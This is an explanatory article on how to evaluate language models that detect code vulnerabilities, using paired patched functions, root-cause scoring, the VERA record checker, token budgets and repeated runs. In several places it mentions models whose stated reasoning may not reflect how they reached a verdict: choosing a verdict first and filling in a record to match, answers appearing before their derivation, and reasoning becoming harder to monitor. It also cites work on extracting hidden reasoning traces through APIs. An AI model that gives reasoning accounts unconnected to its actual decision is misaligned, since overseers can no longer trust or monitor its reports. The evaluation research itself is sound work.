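Suppose a model judges 100 functions with known flaws and the same 100 functions after programmers have repaired them. It flags 90 of the vulnerable versions and 70 of the patched ones, so it is right about 90 vulnerable and 30 patched versions. Its accuracy is

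(90 + 30) / 200 = 60%

The model identifies the right cause for 40 of the 90 flaws it detects. Its judgement is sound on both versions in only 15 pairs, where it identifies the right cause in the vulnerable version and clears the patched version because of the repair.

The table compares the model with two rules that don't analyse anything. One flags every function, and the other flags 80% of functions at random, which matches the model's overall rate of 160 flags in 200 judgements.

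| | Model | Flag everything | Flag 80% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable versions flagged | 90 | 100 | About 80 |
| Patched versions flagged | 70 | 100 | About 80 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | About 50% |
| F1 for verdicts | 69% | 67% | About 62% |
| Right verdict on both versions | 20–30 pairs | 0 pairs | About 16 pairs |
| Right cause named | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both versions handled soundly | 15 pairs | 0 pairs | 0 pairs |

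The F1 score barely distinguishes the model from the rule that flags everything. Counting the pairs in which both verdicts are right works better, but the random rule still gets about 16 of them by luck. Only the measures in the last two rows require the model to analyse the code. They also show that in 25 of the 40 cases where the model named the right cause, it was wrong about the repaired code.

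If 15 of 100 pairs are sound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 23%. An evaluator would need more pairs to distinguish two models whose scores differ by a few points.

### What each part rules out and costs

Without the patched versions, an evaluator could conclude that a model recognises flaws when it only reacts to code that looks risky. Existing patches make pairs fairly easy to collect, but a patched function may contain a second flaw. Lu and colleagues therefore did not count a flag on patched code as an error unless the explanation repeated the old flaw. This rule is fair to a model that finds another real flaw, but it could also leave an invented flaw unpenalised.

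Scoring the root cause a model gives keeps an evaluator from rewarding a correct verdict that rests on a wrong analysis, but the evaluator must first work to establish the true cause. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 draft causes from patches, vulnerability reports and developers' discussions. The evidence was unclear in 94 cases, of which experts could settle only 14, and the rest were dropped. Two experts also worked out the causes of 100 other flaws without seeing GPT-5's drafts, and their conclusions matched the drafts every time. The team had nearly 5,000 annotated flaws but tested models on only the 114 that experts had checked.

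Testing a model on reworded copies of a program guards against mistaking familiarity with the code for understanding. Lu and colleagues made 26 kinds of change but did not alter the lines that caused each flaw. They then compiled every program and had two people check that it still behaved the same way. Five of the 100 programs needed correction. The researchers used short artificial programs, which are less realistic, because automatic changes to real code can alter the flaw itself.

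Running a task several times can show whether a model succeeds at it consistently or only sometimes, which a single run can't. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

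Even six successes in six runs leave a lot of doubt about a model's reliability, because a model with a 61% success rate would get that result about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a success rate below 99% by the same standard requires 299 runs without a failure (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Running the model with reasoning on and off shows whether the reasoning improves the result. The evaluator has to record the effort setting, keep the tools and token limits the same, and make sure the model writes no steps when reasoning is off. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* prevented such steps in tests of 14 models by using special prompts and restricting the output format. Under those conditions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes.

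All five parts together multiply the work. With 200 functions, two wordings, five runs and two reasoning modes, the model has to produce

200 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 4,000 responses

A set of 4,000 long agent runs would cost $40,000 at $10 each, which was roughly the average in one set of cybersecurity tests from early 2026. Single answers without tools cost far less, and with those the experts' time may be the larger expense.

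An evaluation should also let the model answer that an excerpt doesn't contain enough information. METR (2026) points out that an evaluator then has to report both how often the model is right and how many cases it answers. Otherwise, a model could score well by judging only the easiest functions.

### A record that ordinary code can check

To score root causes, someone still has to read prose, and that reader is usually another language model. Hu and colleagues built a system called VERA that reduces this dependence. The model being tested fills in a structured record with four parts:

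1. **Scope:** the relevant pointers, their starting states, the operations on them, and any pointers that share a block of memory.
2. **Trace:** the possible paths through the function, and how each operation changes the state of memory along them.
3. **Findings:** whether the trace breaks the rule for each type of flaw.
4. **Conclusion:** vulnerable or safe.

In the cache function with the outdated comment, for example, the model's mistaken belief about `unlist` appears in the record as a claim that `e` changes from allocated to freed at that line. A program can look up the line, find no operation that frees memory, and reject the claim. It can also detect that the record leaves out the two real calls to `free`.

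The system checks for eight types of error, using ordinary code for most of them and a language model for those that depend on meaning. To test it, the researchers planted errors in existing records by making 13 kinds of edit, such as deleting a step, adding a variable that doesn't exist or reversing the verdict. They knew where each error was, so they didn't have to label the records by hand. They also had language models carry out all eight checks without help from code. The table gives the share of planted errors that each judge caught, across five types of flaw.

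| Error in the record | Main checker in VERA | VERA | GPT-4.1 only | Mistral Large only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing variables, operations or starting states | Code | 53–68% | 53–75% | 98–100% |
| An assumption that the code doesn't support | Model | 20–100% | 25–47% | 90–100% |
| A change of state at the wrong operation or in the wrong order | Code | 100% | 0–50% | 100% |
| Losing track of pointers that share a block | Model | 17–100% | 0–33% | 50–100% |
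| A missing step | Code | 59–71% | 10–44% | 94–100% |
| An invented path through the code | Code | 100% | 68–75% | 99–100% |
| Reliance on code that never runs | Code | 44–91% | 20–35% | 100% |
| A verdict that contradicts the findings | Mostly code | 100% | 86–100% | 89–100% |

VERA's two widest ranges are for the checks that a language model performs, and they depend heavily on which model is used. Its code-based checks are more predictable and rarely reported an error of the wrong type. Mistral Large caught more of the planted errors, but on some checks it wrongly reported errors in up to 26% of the records.

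Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats a language model on every check that relies mainly on code. Their figures contradict this for missing steps and for wrong variables and operations, where the language model, Mistral, caught many more errors and gave almost no false reports. VERA's perfect score for invented paths is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the code only checks that the trace uses path labels the model being tested has already declared. That model could declare a path that doesn't exist and still pass.

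### What the 87% figure measures

A language model judging the reasoning as free text missed 87% of what VERA flagged. The paper describes these as reasoning errors, but nobody independently checked how many of the flags were correct.

In one example that supports the paper's case, a record for the Linux function `disk_seqf_stop` showed a pointer being set to null and used in the next step, but reported no null-pointer flaw. VERA detected the contradiction, while the free-text judge found no error and praised the analysis for tracing all the relevant paths.

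The overall comparison is less clear. The free-text judge read ordinary explanations that the models had written separately from the structured records, so some of the errors it "missed" may not have been in those explanations. The paper's figures for whole records also imply a rate below 87%, since the free-text judges passed about 59–78% of the records that VERA flagged. The 87% may count individual errors instead.

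VERA's code-based checks found an error in at least 91% of the records, so using it to discard unsound reports would discard nearly every report. It is more useful for directing a reviewer to a doubtful claim. A faulty record also does not mean that the verdict is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that even in school mathematics, correct answers often followed invalid steps, especially on harder problems.

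The records are more informative when compared in pairs, one for the vulnerable version of the code and one for the patched version. In 32% of 777 pairs, both records contained exactly the same types of error. This fits with models reacting to the general appearance of the code, which a repair barely changes.

VERA covers five types of flaw in C and C++, all involving pointers, memory or other resources that a program must release. It doesn't cover the faulty length check, where the question is which numbers pass, or a website that shows one customer another's data. It also works from excerpts, so it can't determine what happens in code they leave out. A sparse record may look sounder than a detailed one because it gives VERA less to check. One of the six models failed to produce a usable record in about a quarter of its attempts.

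Even a flawless record doesn't show how the model reached its answer, because the model could choose a verdict first and fill in the fields to match. The planted errors tested the judges, not whether the model relied on its record. To test that, an evaluator could change one field (for instance, mark `e` as still allocated), remove any stated verdict the model could copy, and ask the model to finish.

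### How effort and budget change the result

A low score may mean that a model can't do a task or that the evaluator stopped it too early. The evaluator has to set a token budget as well as the reasoning effort, and the budget covers everything in a run, including tool results.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) kept effort high and varied the budget. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On five benchmarks, the team compared the usual evaluation budgets with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

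| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

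The software budgets were already large, so the small gains there are unsurprising. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The HealthBench result is the most striking, because scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

Token budgets strongly affect the results of cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These longer runs cost about $10 each on average. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about how dangerous it is.

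AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. For the strongest models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI found the largest gains where a model could check its work, for example by running code, and little gain where feedback was weak or absent. Testing with a larger budget may therefore show much more about whether a model can find flaws than about whether it can recognise a harmful request.

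An evaluator can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at what the last doubling achieved. McFadyen and colleagues use

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score rises from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, growth is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. The team treats anything below 1 point as a sign that the score has nearly levelled off. At 10 points, 43% is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

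Allowing repeated submissions can also make a model look too reliable. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it was not. In the runs without feedback, scoring only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. A user who asks whether a request is harmful has no answer key, so an evaluation of that judgement should score the answer the user would receive.

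The team also measured how many tasks a model could solve in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. This is a sensible test of whether a task is within a model's reach, but a model with only a 20% chance of solving a task on each run would still meet the threshold about 26% of the time.

The right measure of success depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can test each result needs only one success, so the best of many runs is the relevant measure of danger. A company that acts on a single verdict needs to know the success rate per run, because the best transcript could make the model seem far more reliable than it is.

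OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its testing. In August 2026, it reported that it ran safety evaluations at its models' lowest reasoning settings to reflect most everyday use. It reported running capability assessments at maximum effort to find an upper limit. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also published curves across effort levels instead of single scores.

Testing only the lowest and highest effort settings can still miss the best one. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. The lowest setting isn't always the least safe, since Apple's researchers found that reasoning made models catch less harm when false alarms had to be rare. A harm judge therefore needs testing at the setting it will use.

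A clear result states the conditions it applies to. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in its test.

### When only a summary is visible

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries commercial models provide are much shorter than their hidden reasoning. In 9 of 18 cases from one Claude model, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before the steps that derived it.

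The test with 100 pairs still works when the model's reasoning is hidden, because it scores the verdict and cause in the final report. If a model keeps naming the right cause when the code is reworded, and stops reporting the flaw after the repair, its reports depend on the flaw. An evaluator can also compare runs with reasoning on and off to see whether the reasoning improves the reports overall.

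A summary of a model's hidden reasoning can't establish which steps produced the verdict, because the evaluator can't cut or edit the reasoning itself to see whether the verdict changes. The summary may also omit steps that were in the reasoning, and its mistakes may come from the model that wrote it. Even full access to the reasoning might not show which steps mattered. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

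A summary may also omit an outside influence on the verdict, such as a comment calling the code safe. To test for that influence, the evaluator can delete the comment, run the model several more times and compare the verdicts.
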